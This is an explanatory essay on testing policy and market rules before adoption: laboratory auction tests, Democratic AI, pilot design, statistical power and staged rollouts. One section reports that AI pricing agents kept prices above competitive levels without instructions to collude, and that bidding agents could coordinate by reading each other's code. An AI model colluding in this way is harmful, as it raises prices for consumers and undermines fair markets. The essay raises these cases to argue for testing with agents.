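By 2000 the FCC was paying testers for the errors they found. It had built a system that let companies make all-or-nothing bids on packages of licences, and it hired a firm called Cybernomics to test the system at the University of Arizona. Under Cybernomics' *Plans and Procedures for the Experimental Testing of the FCC Package Bidding*, students would keep their profits from the auction, at one real dollar for every 100,000 experimental dollars, and earn a bounty for each software error they found. A student who paid 40 million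 for a licence worth 42 million to her would earn $20. Cybernomics also wrote a second program to check who had won, using a different method of calculation.

Ten graduate students took part in the first test, in August 2000, and some played several bidders at once. The FCC's *Package Bidding System Arizona Test Results* records many trivial problems, such as menus of different sizes, but also some serious ones. Bidders could increase their eligibility, the limit on how much they may bid for, despite the activity rule. When the organisers tried to lower the minimum bid increase from 10 to 7 per cent during the auction, a defect prevented them. A simulation of bidders alone would have missed that defect, because it appeared only when the organisers used their own controls.

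The next testers were 21 pupils from a Washington high school. The FCC paid them $15 an hour and $50 for each improvement, and got about ten, according to RCR Wireless' *High-school students test auction software*. An official explained that graduate schools had wanted to take part so they could later charge real bidders for advice.

A laboratory test can also lead to a new design. In 2004 the FCC asked the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt to test a package auction it had built. Tests with paid student bidders showed that the auction was too complicated and produced poor results for both the FCC and the bidders. Related designs did no better. Goeree and Holt then proposed packages that nest inside one another, such as regions within a whole country. The computer only has to compare the bid for each package with the best total for its parts. The FCC used a two-level version in 2008.

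### The Medicare auction

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays for equipment such as wheelchairs. In 2009 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs it, held auctions in nine metropolitan areas to set the prices it would pay suppliers. The lowest bids won, but two rules were odd. The agency paid every winner the median of the winning bids, so many winners would get less than they had asked for. Winners could withdraw after they learned the price.

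Suppose Medicare wants three wheelchairs, and five suppliers can each provide one, at costs of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500. In a standard auction, the three lowest bidders win and each receive the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. If everybody bids honestly, the price is $400, which covers all three winners' costs. Under Medicare's rules, honest bids give a price of $200, so the supplier with a cost of $300 withdraws.

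Now suppose the two most expensive suppliers bid $50 each. Such a "low-ball" bid secures a place among the winners in case the others' bids set a high price, and the supplier risks nothing because it can withdraw if they don't. But the winning bids are now $50, $50 and $100, so the price is $50. All three winners withdraw, and Medicare gets no wheelchairs.

*The CMS Auction* (Merlob, Plott and Zhang, 2011) tested whether people would behave like this. According to Caltech, Plott had set the problem to a class, and two of the students spent a year on it. In each session, 12 or 16 students played suppliers, each with one unit to sell and a random cost between 100 and 1,000. The buyer wanted seven units. The competitive price is the price that honest bidding would produce in the standard auction.

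| Rules | Suppliers | Units bought, out of 7 | Price as a share of the competitive price | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction | 12 | 7.0 | 104% | 98% |
| Medicare's rules, first series | 12 | 4.2 | 70% | 56% |
| Medicare's rules, later series | 12 | 2.2 | 35% | 37% |
| Medicare's rules | 16 | 1.7 | 33% | 25% |
| Standard price, but winners may withdraw | 12 | 5.8 | 84% | 88% |
| Median price, but winners may not withdraw | 12 | 7.0 | 89% | 97% |

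In 138 rounds under Medicare's rules, the buyer got all seven units only three times and nothing in about one round in five. Low-ball bids rose from 12 to 26 per cent of all bids as students gained experience, so a single short session would have understated the problem. When the experimenters charged a fee for bidding, the low-ball bids disappeared, which suggests that students had made them because bidding was free rather than to hurt rivals.

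The last two rows show why repairing only one rule would not have been enough. Banning withdrawals forced some suppliers to sell at a loss, even though it looks like a success. The students had to take part, but real suppliers could stay away.

The agency defended its auction, reporting savings of about $200 million in the first year. In 2013 it extended the programme to about 100 more areas with both rules in place. Both have since changed. In 2015 Congress required bidders to post a bond that they could lose by refusing a contract, and in 2018, eight years after the experiment, the agency replaced the median price with the highest winning bid.

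### Democratic AI

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at Google DeepMind used paid participants both to help an AI system design a rule and to test it. The participants played a game about sharing the proceeds of a joint investment. Four players receive coins in every round. One always gets 10, and the other three get the same smaller amount, or 10 each in the equal version. Each player privately decides how many coins to keep and how many to put in a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among the players.

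Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of her 10 coins, and the others contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and three traditional rules would divide it like this:

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Rich player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

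If *C* is the total contribution and ρ is the fraction of her own coins that a player contributes, the liberal egalitarian payment to player *i* is

$$1.6\,C\,\frac{\rho_i}{\rho_1+\rho_2+\rho_3+\rho_4}$$

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin she contributes, so people contribute less as the game goes on. The libertarian rule makes contributing worthwhile for everyone but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule gives the rich player less than she contributes. When the researchers tried it, rich players' contributions stayed flat while other players' rose.

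Training an AI system directly on people would have taken too long and cost too much, so the researchers collected games from people and trained neural networks to imitate how those people contributed and voted. A second network, the designer, tried out ways of dividing the fund among these virtual players and learned which ones won their votes. The researchers tested its rule on new people, added the new games to the training data and repeated the process. The training used about 4,000 sets of data from pilot games.

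They also used the virtual players to find the toughest opponent, running blends of the three traditional rules in many proportions against each other. The liberal egalitarian rule did best, so they recruited more people for the comparison with that rule.

In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and then voted on which to play again for money. If three of the four players voted for a rule, the group had a 75 per cent chance of getting it, so nobody had a reason to vote tactically.

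| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| An AI rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |

The AI's rule broadly follows the liberal egalitarian one, but pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. It ignores earlier rounds, so the researchers could draw the whole rule as a chart. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was narrow. When the other players had only 2 or 4 coins each, it got 47.4 per cent of the votes, too close to half to show a preference either way.

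The comparison with the other AI rule is the most useful for judging simulations. Koster and colleagues trained that rule on virtual players who learned to maximise their own earnings, as the AI Economist's agents did. It paid mainly the three poorer players, who held most of the votes. When real people played, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everybody worse off. When all four players started with 10 coins, people had no clear preference between the two rules, so the human data made a difference only when players started with unequal amounts.

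The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They rewarded poorer players too little for giving most of what they had. Koster and colleagues concede that the referees had seen far fewer games than the AI, and warn that a system trained to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense. Winning a vote in a game also does not give anyone authority to impose a rule.

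In a 2025 follow-up, the team applied the method to a game in which a planner hands out resources from a common pool, and players can return them with interest or keep them. If too many players keep them, the pool runs dry. This time the researchers trained the planner to maximise the players' total return, not their votes. It learned to give more when the pool was full, and to give less for a while to players who had kept their share. Groups earned more under it than under the simpler rules the team tried. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote an explainable rule that performed about as well and was more popular. The same team ran both studies, so the second does not independently replicate the first.

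### From the laboratory to the field

The players in Democratic AI spent 20 to 30 minutes on the game and earned up to £8. The experiment assigned wealth at random, and the inequality ended with the session. A rich player could refuse to contribute, but she could not hire an accountant, move abroad or campaign against the rule. Assigning values to participants leaves out another difficulty, because a real trader has to work out what a stall is worth before she can bid.

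The time participants have also matters. Early tests of the FCC's package auctions went well, but participants struggled in later tests. In *Comments on the Second Wye River Package Bidding Conference*, the economists Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom asked which result would carry over to real bidders, who would have more time and put far more effort into understanding the rules. Small details of an experiment can also change its result. Guala (2007) says in *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics* that researchers have tried almost every variation of games in which selfish behaviour benefits the individual but hurts the group, and that different arrangements have significant effects.

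Merlob and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the Medicare auction to work should explain why the principles that operated so clearly in the laboratory would not operate outside it. This is a good argument when a design fails in the laboratory and the experimenters can explain why. Professional suppliers can see at least as easily as students that a low-ball bid costs them nothing, and Cramton, Ellermeyer and Katzman report that many bidders in the real Medicare auctions did make such bids.

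However, the real programme signed up enough suppliers to keep going, while the laboratory auctions often bought nothing. The experiment predicted the kind of behaviour correctly but exaggerated its effect. A design's success in the laboratory is also weaker evidence than its failure, because a company with a year and a team of lawyers may find a loophole that twelve students missed in 90 minutes.

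### When the participants are AI agents

Software now sets prices and places bids in some markets, so a rule that worked with students may be used with very different participants. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews experiments in which separate pricing agents reached prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Economists found that in areas with only two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both stations used it, which suggests that the software weakened competition.

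Agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Suppose two sellers each pay £6 for an item, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever seller is cheaper. If both charge £10, they split the customers and earn £200 each. A seller who cuts the price to £9 earns £300 that day, but if the rival then matches the cut, both earn £150 a day from then on. An agent that has learned to expect this response will leave its price at £10.

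Other researchers think the agents stop experimenting too soon. An agent may try a lower price, do badly for an unrelated reason and never try it again. Making agents experiment more has lowered prices in some simulations, but it would probably have less effect on agents that have learned to punish price cuts.

Hadfield and Koh argue against treating AI agents as if they were people. Agents might, for instance, read each other's code. Suppose two players play a game once. They earn 5 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does, but a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns 10 and leaves the partner with nothing. Betrayal earns more whatever the other player does. But if both use a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither can gain by switching to another program, because the other player's program would then stop cooperating. Two bidding agents could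 keep their bids low in the same way, even in an auction that happens only once.

Bidders' speed can matter as much as their strategy. eBay auctions end at a fixed time, and Chen and colleagues report that in one sample, 40 per cent of computer auctions received their last bid in the final five minutes. On Amazon, which extended its auctions after a late bid, the figure was about 3 per cent. An AI agent can bid in the last second every time, so a fixed deadline that is tolerable when all bidders are people may be unfair when some use agents.

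Hadfield and Koh add that small differences between people and AI agents can grow as participants respond to one another, and that findings about today's agents may not hold for later ones. A city that expects traders to use agents should therefore run its laboratory test with only people, only agents, and a mix of both. In at least one run, every trader should use the same AI model, because copies of one model may coordinate most easily. Agents cost little to test, so the city can repeat these runs whenever traders adopt a new model.

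### Paying people to break the rules

People who are trying to make money from an auction may never look for its rarer loopholes, so the city should also pay some people solely to find them. These testers need the complete rules and a working copy of the program. They should have no plans to bid in the real auction or advise anyone who will, because bidders and their advisers might keep quiet about a flaw they could profit from. The city can also have an AI system look for loopholes, preferably one from a different developer than the system that designed the auction.

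The testers should be free to do whatever real traders might do, even if the rules forbid it. They could agree on bids beforehand, register under two names, or win a stall and refuse to pay. Officials should take part too, by changing a setting halfway through and making some deliberate mistakes. In the FCC's December 2000 test, the only anomaly in the optimisation software's results followed an accidental action by an FCC staff member, according to the agency's *Test Results Report*.

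A flat bounty encourages testers to report many small errors instead of spending a day on a serious one. The city might pay £50 for a confusing screen and £2,000 for a way for two traders to halve the price of a stall. It should also pay something to the second person who finds the same flaw, because two independent discoveries suggest that real traders will find it too. Somebody other than the designer should decide which reports earn a bounty, and the city should keep every report, including those the designer rejects.

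After each repair, new testers should try to exploit the revised rules, since a repair can create another loophole. If they find nothing, that is only limited evidence that the rules are sound. If each team has a 30 per cent chance of discovering a particular flaw, five independent teams will all miss it 17 per cent of the time. Teams with the same training will tend to miss the same flaws, so adding a team of market traders may be more useful than adding a fifth team of economists.

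## Running a pilot that can show failure

Paid testers can find loopholes in the market-stall auction, but none of them will lose a month's income if they fail to win a stall. Officials need a pilot to see how people behave when the rule affects their own lives. Many pilots cannot show that a rule has failed, because the organisers choose promising places, give them extra help and count whatever goes well as success.

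The AI-designed booking rule described at the beginning has receptionists at doctors' surgeries sort callers by need instead of by who rang first. A health service considering it should settle most of the pilot's design before any receptionist uses the rule.

### Decisions to make before the start

The health service must first decide what would count as failure. Suppose patients with urgent problems wait too long, and the rule is worth adopting only if it cuts their average wait by at least two days. The pilot will produce a range of plausible estimates. If the range runs from half a day shorter to 3.5 days shorter, the rule reduces waits. If it runs from one day longer to 1.8 days shorter, the rule has failed, because even the largest plausible cut is less than two days. If it runs from half a day longer to 2.5 days shorter, the pilot has not settled the question, and officials should agree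 before it starts what they will do in that case.

The pilot also needs a measure of success that a bad policy would fail. In *Lessons Learned from Sandboxing, Piloting and Policy Experimentation with AI*, Miller (2025) interviewed Bijon Islam, a consultant on a Bangladeshi pilot of an online lending platform for small businesses. The pilot's main target was to get 100 loans into borrowers' accounts, and only six had gone out by the time of the interview. This target could reveal that the platform was slow but not that it was harmful, because a loan would count even if it ruined the business.

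Next, the service should draw lots to decide which towns get the new rule, perhaps after pairing towns with populations of similar size and age. Only the rule and chance could then explain a difference between the groups. Drawing lots among individual patients would not work, because patients at one surgery compete for the same appointments, and those under the new rule might push the others back. Patients in a town also share a hospital.

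The pilot has to last until people have adapted. Patients need time to learn which descriptions of their symptoms get them an appointment. Gordon Clarke, a payments consultant, told Miller that Thailand's PromptPay system took five to seven years to reach its high rate of use. Few pilots can last that long, but this one should cover at least a winter, when surgeries are busiest. Measuring the effect several times will show whether it is growing or fading.

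Someone who gains nothing from the pilot's success should measure its results. A receptionist who knows that urgent waits are being measured can record a slow urgent case as routine. Outside staff could instead use hospital records and telephone a random sample of residents in both groups of towns, including people who gave up trying to book.

Finally, the service should publish its plan before the pilot starts. The plan should state the main measure, the threshold for failure, the number of towns, the method of analysis and the date when the service will publish the results, whatever they are. It should also include the AI system's forecast, so that officials can score it against the results. Without a plan, analysts can look at many measures and report only the ones that improved. If a rule does nothing and analysts check 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm,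 the chance that at least one will appear to show an effect is 64 per cent.

### How many people and how many towns

The smaller the effect, the more people a pilot needs. Researchers express the effect as a share of the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from one another. If the standard deviation of waits is ten days, a cut of two days is an effect of 0.2. When lots decide each person's group separately, the number of people needed in each group is

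$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84}{0.2^2} = 392$$

where *d* is the effect. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives the pilot 80 per cent power, meaning that it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if the effect is real. Even a pilot of this size will therefore miss one real improvement in five. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

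Randomising towns raises the number further. People in the same town share doctors, a hospital and a flu outbreak, so each extra person adds less information than a stranger from elsewhere would. If the service measures *m* people in each town and the correlation between people in the same town is ρ, it has to multiply the sample by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 100 people per town and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The pilot then needs about 2,330 people in each group, or 24 towns per group and 48 in total. Other cases give these numbers of towns per group:

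| People measured per town | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 39 | 143 |
| 100 | 8 | 24 | 132 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 130 |

The correlation of 0.33 in the last column is high but realistic. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports that value for the test scores of pupils at the same school. When the correlation is high, measuring ten times as many people in each town hardly helps, so money is usually better spent on more towns. The formula slightly underestimates how many towns are needed when there are few, so statisticians often add one or two to each group.

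A pilot that compares one town with another cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effects of anything else that happened in either town, however many residents it measures. The city with a single market has the same problem. It could switch between the old and new auctions in randomly chosen months, although traders may carry habits from one month into the next.

### What a quiet year cannot rule out

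Averages can improve in a pilot even when the new rule carries a risk of rare disasters. Suppose that none of the 24 towns has a disaster, such as a hospital having to turn away emergencies, during a year under the new rule. If each town has a probability *p* of such a disaster in a year, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)²⁴. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 12 per cent, so the pilot can rule out only rates above that. The rule of three gives a quick approximation of the highest plausible rate after *n* trials without an event, which is 3/*n*, or 12.5 per cent for 24 towns.

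In a country with 500 towns, a rate of 12 per cent would mean 60 disasters a year. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, the health service would need about 300 towns to go a year without a disaster, and a trial that large would be closer to national adoption than to a pilot.

Even this limit assumes that disasters strike towns independently, but a software fault could hit every town on the same day. Some disasters also cannot occur in a pilot. During a pilot, ambulances can drive to the next town if one hospital fills up, but they can't when every town has adopted the rule and every hospital is full.

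Officials can get earlier warning by counting milder events that often precede a disaster and are common enough to compare between groups, such as an urgent caller waiting more than a day and then going to hospital by ambulance. Officials can also ask people to look for ways to cause the disaster on purpose, as with the auction. But no number of towns without a disaster proves that a rule is safe, so officials still need a way to undo it.

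### When a different organisation takes over

A pilot may measure an effect correctly and still mislead if someone else runs the policy afterwards. Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that children learned more when charities helped schools hire extra teachers on short contracts, which give teachers a reason to work hard if renewal depends on performance. In 2009 Kenya's government announced that it would fund contract teachers, and Bold and colleagues tested whether it could match a charity's results. They randomly divided 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces into three groups of 64. The charity World Vision managed a contract teacher at each school in the first group, the government did so in the second, and the third group got no contract teachers.

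The pilot ran for 17 months. Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and by 0.02 in the government's, although the contracts were identical on paper. The government paid salaries later and visited schools less often than the charity did. Four months into the pilot, under political pressure, it also hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them, which may have persuaded teachers in the government's part of the pilot that their jobs did not depend on performance. Bold and colleagues call this explanation tentative.

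The size of the gap is also uncertain. The government's schools happened to start with higher scores, and the gap between charity and government is 0.16 with an adjustment for this but 0.03 without it. The adjustment is reasonable, but an analyst who sees both figures first can pick the method that gives the preferred result, so a plan published beforehand should fix the method. The plausible range for the government's effect is about −0.16 to 0.20. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that the government could repeat the charity's success, but does not prove that it could not.

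The organisation that will run the policy should also run the pilot, with its ordinary staff, budget and delays. During a pilot of the booking rule, the AI developer's engineers might answer every receptionist's question, but they could not do that for thousands of surgeries. The health service could measure the effect of this extra help by giving half of the pilot towns access to the engineers and the other half its usual help desk.

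It should also adopt the version it tested. Kenya's 18,000 teachers got non-renewable two-year contracts, which removed the incentive. In the pilot, scores rose most, by 0.4 standard deviations, where teachers earned more and the school's committee, which includes parents, was trained to oversee them. That figure comes from few schools, but the government did not adopt the versions that had worked best in its own schools.

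### Gains at other people's expense

Suppose a city has 200 unemployed graduates and 40 vacancies. Without help, 20 of the first 100 graduates and 20 of the second 100 would find jobs. If an agency coaches the first 100, 25 of them find jobs, leaving 15 jobs for the others. A trial comparing the two groups would show a gain of 10 percentage points, although 40 graduates find jobs with or without the coaching.

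Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, looked for this spillover when the French government paid private agencies to help graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. They first drew lots to determine whether each of 235 areas would offer help to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of its eligible graduates. They then drew lots to choose which graduates would get the offer. This let them compare graduates who had no help in areas with the programme against graduates in areas without it.

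After eight months, the programme looked successful when participants were compared with untreated graduates in the same areas. For every 1,000 participants, 57 more had a stable job than if they had done only as well as these neighbours. But the neighbours were doing worse than graduates in areas without the programme, and compared with that second group, participants had gained only 36 jobs per 1,000. There were about 2,300 untreated neighbours for every 1,000 participants, and an estimated 48 of them had missed out on a job because of the programme. More people had therefore missed out on a job than gained one. By 12 months, the advantage of those who received the offer had also disappeared, which a pilot that stopped at eight months would have missed.

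These estimates are imprecise, and Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the net loss too seriously, since a net effect of zero is well within the margin of error. Displacement did not clearly increase with the share of graduates who got the offer. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, at first reported that the programme had displaced nobody, but the later analysis found more displacement in depressed areas during the recession, where competition for jobs would make it most likely.

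The remedy is to vary the share of people under the new rule from place to place, and to measure everyone it might affect. The French trial had trouble doing this because eligible graduates made up only 19 per cent of young job seekers on average, so making offers to three-quarters of them instead of a quarter reached less than an extra 10 per cent of the people competing for jobs. If the health service suspects that surgeries with the new rule will send patients to neighbouring surgeries, it could introduce the rule at none of the surgeries in some towns, half in others and all in the rest.

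### Favourable sites

China has tried out policies locally on a larger scale than almost any other country. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to trace 633 experiments between 1980 and 2020. The commission that guides many of them says the sites should be fairly representative of the country. Yet in 80.7 per cent of the experiments, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out, compared with about half if sites had been chosen at random. For example, a carbon trading trial that began in 2011 took place in five large cities and two provinces, all among the most developed parts of the country. The policy went national in 2021 after that single round.

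Rich places are reasonable places to start because they tend to have capable officials and can more easily absorb a failure. But Wang and Yang found that these advantages do not fully explain the pattern, and they attribute nearly half of it to conflicting incentives at different levels of government. Local politicians who still hoped for promotion were keener to take part, and ministers' personal connections affected where they placed experiments. Local governments also spent almost 5 per cent more on the policy area during a trial, but not when the policy went national.

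The central government did not fully allow for these advantages. It was more likely to adopt a policy if the test sites had a windfall from land sales during the trial, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. Once policies were adopted nationally, places that resembled the test sites benefited most.

To avoid this, a government can list every eligible place, divide the list into rich and poor places, and choose pilot sites by lottery within each group. It should limit spending at each site to what it could afford everywhere, and have auditors check. It should promote local officials only for running the trial as planned, not for getting a good result. If the government wants to begin in a rich city for safety, it should run a second trial in poorer places before extending the policy to them.

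Local trials are still worth running. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) estimate in *Laboratories of Autocracy* that the economic losses from centralising policymaking in China have far exceeded the gains. But officials seldom cancel a failed experiment openly. It usually just stops spreading, so other governments have little chance to learn from it.

### Small trials and missing failures

Failures disappear from academic journals as well. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, that leaves people's options and costs unchanged. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials of nudges in journal articles with every suitable trial run by two American teams that test nudges for government agencies. The government trials included a letter encouraging service members to save for retirement and a postcard asking people to repair their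 homes.

| | Journal articles | Government teams |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in the share of people who act | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| People in a typical group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect with an 80 per cent chance of detection | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

When only successful trials are published, the published results of small trials overstate the true effect. In a trial with 80 per cent power to detect an effect of 6.3 points, a positive estimate is statistically significant only if it is above about 4.4 points. If the true effect is 1.4 points, every significant positive estimate is at least three times the true effect. In an earlier version of their study, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers write up and publish only about one in ten trials with no significant result. The final version attributes about 70 per cent of the gap between journal and government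 results to this selective publication, which low power made worse. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For instance, the academic trials more often involved personal contact, while the government teams relied more on letters and emails.

The government teams avoided the problem by running large trials and recording every one, whatever the result. Of the 126 trials in the comparison, only 16 had become academic papers, and successes were over-represented among those 16 too. Anyone who read only the papers would therefore overestimate how well even these careful teams' trials had worked.

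People who know the published literature seem to have absorbed its bias. When DellaVigna and Linos asked for forecasts of the government teams' average effect, the median answer was 4 points. Nudge practitioners forecast 1.95, much closer to the actual effect. An AI system that has learned from published studies may also forecast too large an effect. A ministry that keeps a register of all its own trials can give it to the system and ask for a new forecast before deciding how large the next pilot should be. If the register suggests an effect of 1.4 points, a pilot that can detect only effects of 6 points or more would waste money.

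### Changes that no town can try alone

Some rules work only if everybody adopts them. A new currency in one town would have to compete with the old one, because neighbouring shops would still use the old money and employers elsewhere would still pay wages in it. A town also cannot adopt its own constitution, since it would remain under the national courts and parliament.

A government can still pilot the parts. A small trial of a digital currency can show whether the payment app works and whether shopkeepers use it. Clarke told Miller that adoption had stalled in several emerging economies, partly because users saw no clear benefit. But a small trial cannot show what would happen to commercial banks if the whole country moved its savings into the new currency during a panic. Clarke also said governments need to be clear about their aims for the economy before setting up such trials, because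 guidance on running a trial does not supply those aims.

Eleven countries began using the euro for accounts and electronic payments in 1999, three years before notes and coins appeared. This period was close to a trial run, and it gave banks and shops time to correct practical faults. It could not show how countries that shared an interest rate would cope with a debt crisis, and their difficulty in doing so became obvious only about a decade later.

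Before changing an electoral system, officials can hold a mock election to see how many people fill in the new ballot paper wrongly. They can also recalculate past results under the new rule, but this assumes that parties and voters would have behaved the same way, which is the mistake made by the planner who forecast a 40-minute trip on Braess's roads. Evidence from countries that have made a similar change is more realistic, though those countries differ in many other ways. A government can also schedule a later vote on whether to keep the system, but this is a review rather than a pilot because the whole country is already living under the new rule. New Zealanders chose proportional representation in 1993, first used it in 1996 and voted to keep it in 2011.

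### Experimenting on citizens

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. This is odd, because a government that imposes an untested rule on the whole country also experiments on people without their consent, and learns less. When there are too few places for everyone, as with Kenya's extra teachers, drawing lots is also a fair way to allocate them.

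But the objection has force in some cases. Residents of a pilot town may have no other surgery to call, in which case they can't refuse to take part as volunteers in a medical trial can. A pilot may also harm people outside the group it treats. In France, the graduates who probably lost jobs got no help in return, and the participants could not consent on their behalf. Those graduates seem to have lost only a few months, but a pilot of housing or medical care could do lasting damage to people in the same position.

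Doctors justify a randomised trial partly by uncertainty about which treatment is better. The health service can apply the same test. If it already has good evidence that sorting callers by need saves lives, it should not withhold the rule from half the towns just to measure the benefit more precisely. Nor should it use a lottery to take away something people have a legal right to, such as emergency care.

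When individual consent is impractical, the service owes people other protections. It can tell residents about the pilot, name an official who will answer complaints, let patients book the old way if they struggle with the new rule, and compensate anyone the pilot harms. Somebody outside the project should review the risks, including risks to people in neighbouring towns. American research rules exempt many federal studies of public benefit programmes from the usual ethics review if the agency lists the study publicly before it begins. Listing a study lets people object, but it does not replace an independent review when the pilot could do serious harm.

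These protections can affect the results. If many patients opt out, the pilot measures the effect of offering the rule, which may be smaller than the effect of imposing it. Residents who know about the pilot may also try harder to make it succeed or fail. The service should accept these distortions and record how many people opted out and why. If elderly patients opt out because they cannot explain their symptoms to a receptionist, the service has found a fault in the rule that the average waiting time would not show.

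## Rolling out in stages with a way back

When the booking rule passes its pilot in 24 towns, patients in the country's other 476 towns are still using the old one. In a staged rollout, officials extend the new rule to those towns in steps. They have to choose how large each step is, how long to wait before the next one, what to watch in the meantime and who can stop the rollout.

### The size of each step

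Suppose *n* households have lived under a new rule and none has suffered a rare disaster, such as a wrongful eviction. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. If the next step covers ten times as many households, the number of disasters could reach

$$10n \times \frac{3}{n} = 30$$

whatever *n* is. If the next step covers only twice as many, the limit is about six. Officials who could not accept 30 wrongful evictions should therefore take smaller steps, even if the first one went perfectly.

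The wait between steps should be longer than the delay before harm shows. If officials keep adding households without waiting, the number harmed before the first results arrive is

$$\text{households added per month} \times \text{delay in months} \times \text{share harmed}$$

With 50,000 households a month, a delay of three months and harm to 5 per cent, that comes to 7,500 households.

The person who can halt the rollout should gain nothing from its finishing on time. Each new step should need a fresh decision, so that the rollout does not advance if officials are busy or disagree. Stopping new entries is much easier than returning people to the old rule, so officials can set a lower threshold for a pause than for a reversal.

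### A schedule for one benefit rule

Suppose a million working households receive a housing benefit, and the benefit office sets each payment once a year from the previous year's income. An AI system proposes resetting payments every month from employers' payroll reports. Officials could first calculate every household's payment both ways for six months while still paying the old amount. This would show who would lose money, but not how anyone would respond to the change.

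They could then extend the rule as follows, keeping 20,000 randomly chosen households on the old rule for comparison. The figures are invented.

| Month | Households on the new rule | What officials can see before the next step | They stop if | Cost of going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | Late payments after one month, rent arrears after three | 3% of payments are a week late, or arrears are 1.5 points above the comparison group | £0.2 million |
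| 4 | 20,000 | The same, with less random error | Arrears are 0.7 points above | £2 million |
| 10 | 100,000 | Evictions, which take nine months | Evictions are 30% above | £10 million |
| 22 | 400,000 | Whether landlords turn claimants away | Refusals rise by 5 points | £40 million |
| 28 | 980,000 | Changes in working hours, which take two years | Average earnings are 2% below | £98 million |
| 40 | 1,000,000, and the old software closes | | | £160 million and 18 months |

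If 8 per cent of the comparison group are in arrears, a harmless rule would exceed the first arrears threshold about 1 per cent of the time, and a rule that raised arrears by 3 percentage points would exceed it 98 per cent of the time. The eviction threshold can't be used until the rule is tested on the larger group. If one household in 200 loses its home each year, a group of 2,000 has about ten evictions a year, too few to distinguish a 30 per cent rise from chance.

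Landlords deal with households under both rules, so the comparison group cannot show whether landlords have started refusing claimants. Officials would have to survey landlords and compare their answers with those from a survey done before the rollout.

While the old software is still running, going back costs £100 per household because staff have to recalculate and correct each payment. Once it has been closed, going back also means rebuilding it, which costs another £60 million. The last step adds only 20,000 households, but it needs the most careful decision.

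### Starting with one of two linked reforms

The benefit rule is a single change. When communist governments fell in eastern Europe, their successors had to change many linked rules, and economists argued about whether to do so suddenly or gradually. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models a government that chooses the speed and order of its reforms without knowing how they will turn out.

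Suppose a government wants to free prices and sell state factories. The two reforms together have an even chance of working. Over ten years they bring 100 a year if they work and lose 80 a year if they don't. After one year everybody knows whether they work, and undoing both then costs 200. The government could instead free prices first. One reform without the other loses 30 a year, but after a year everybody also knows whether the package would work, and going back then costs only 20.

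If the government does both at once, it gets 1,000 if they work and −80 − 200 = −280 if they fail, or 360 on average. If it starts with prices, it gets −30 + 900 = 870 or −30 − 20 = −50, or 410 on average. Grigoriadis, in *Transition*, a set of lecture slides on the model, divides the difference into three parts:

$$\text{gradual} - \text{sudden} = \underbrace{130}_{\text{option of early reversal}} - \underbrace{50}_{\text{cost of delay}} - \underbrace{30}_{\text{interim suffering}} = 50$$

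The option is worth 130 because there is an even chance of failure, in which case the government pays 20 instead of losing 280. The result depends on the numbers:

| What changes | Both at once | One first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 | 410 |
| One reform alone loses 100 a year, not 30 | 360 | 340 |
| The first reform reveals nothing about the package | 360 | 280 |
| The chance of success is 90% | 872 | 778 |
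| The chance of success is 20% | −24 | 134 |

The last row shows why gradual reform can be easier to start. Voters who give the package a 20 per cent chance of success would reject it but accept the first step. If that step goes well, they lose 30 a year by staying where they are, lose 20 by going back, or gain 100 a year by going on. The link between the reforms makes the first year painful, but it then gives voters a reason to support the second reform.

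Dewatripont and Roland also recommend ordering reforms so that early ones create supporters for later ones. China let farmers sell surplus crops years before it reformed most of its state factories, so many people had already gained when the harder reforms began.

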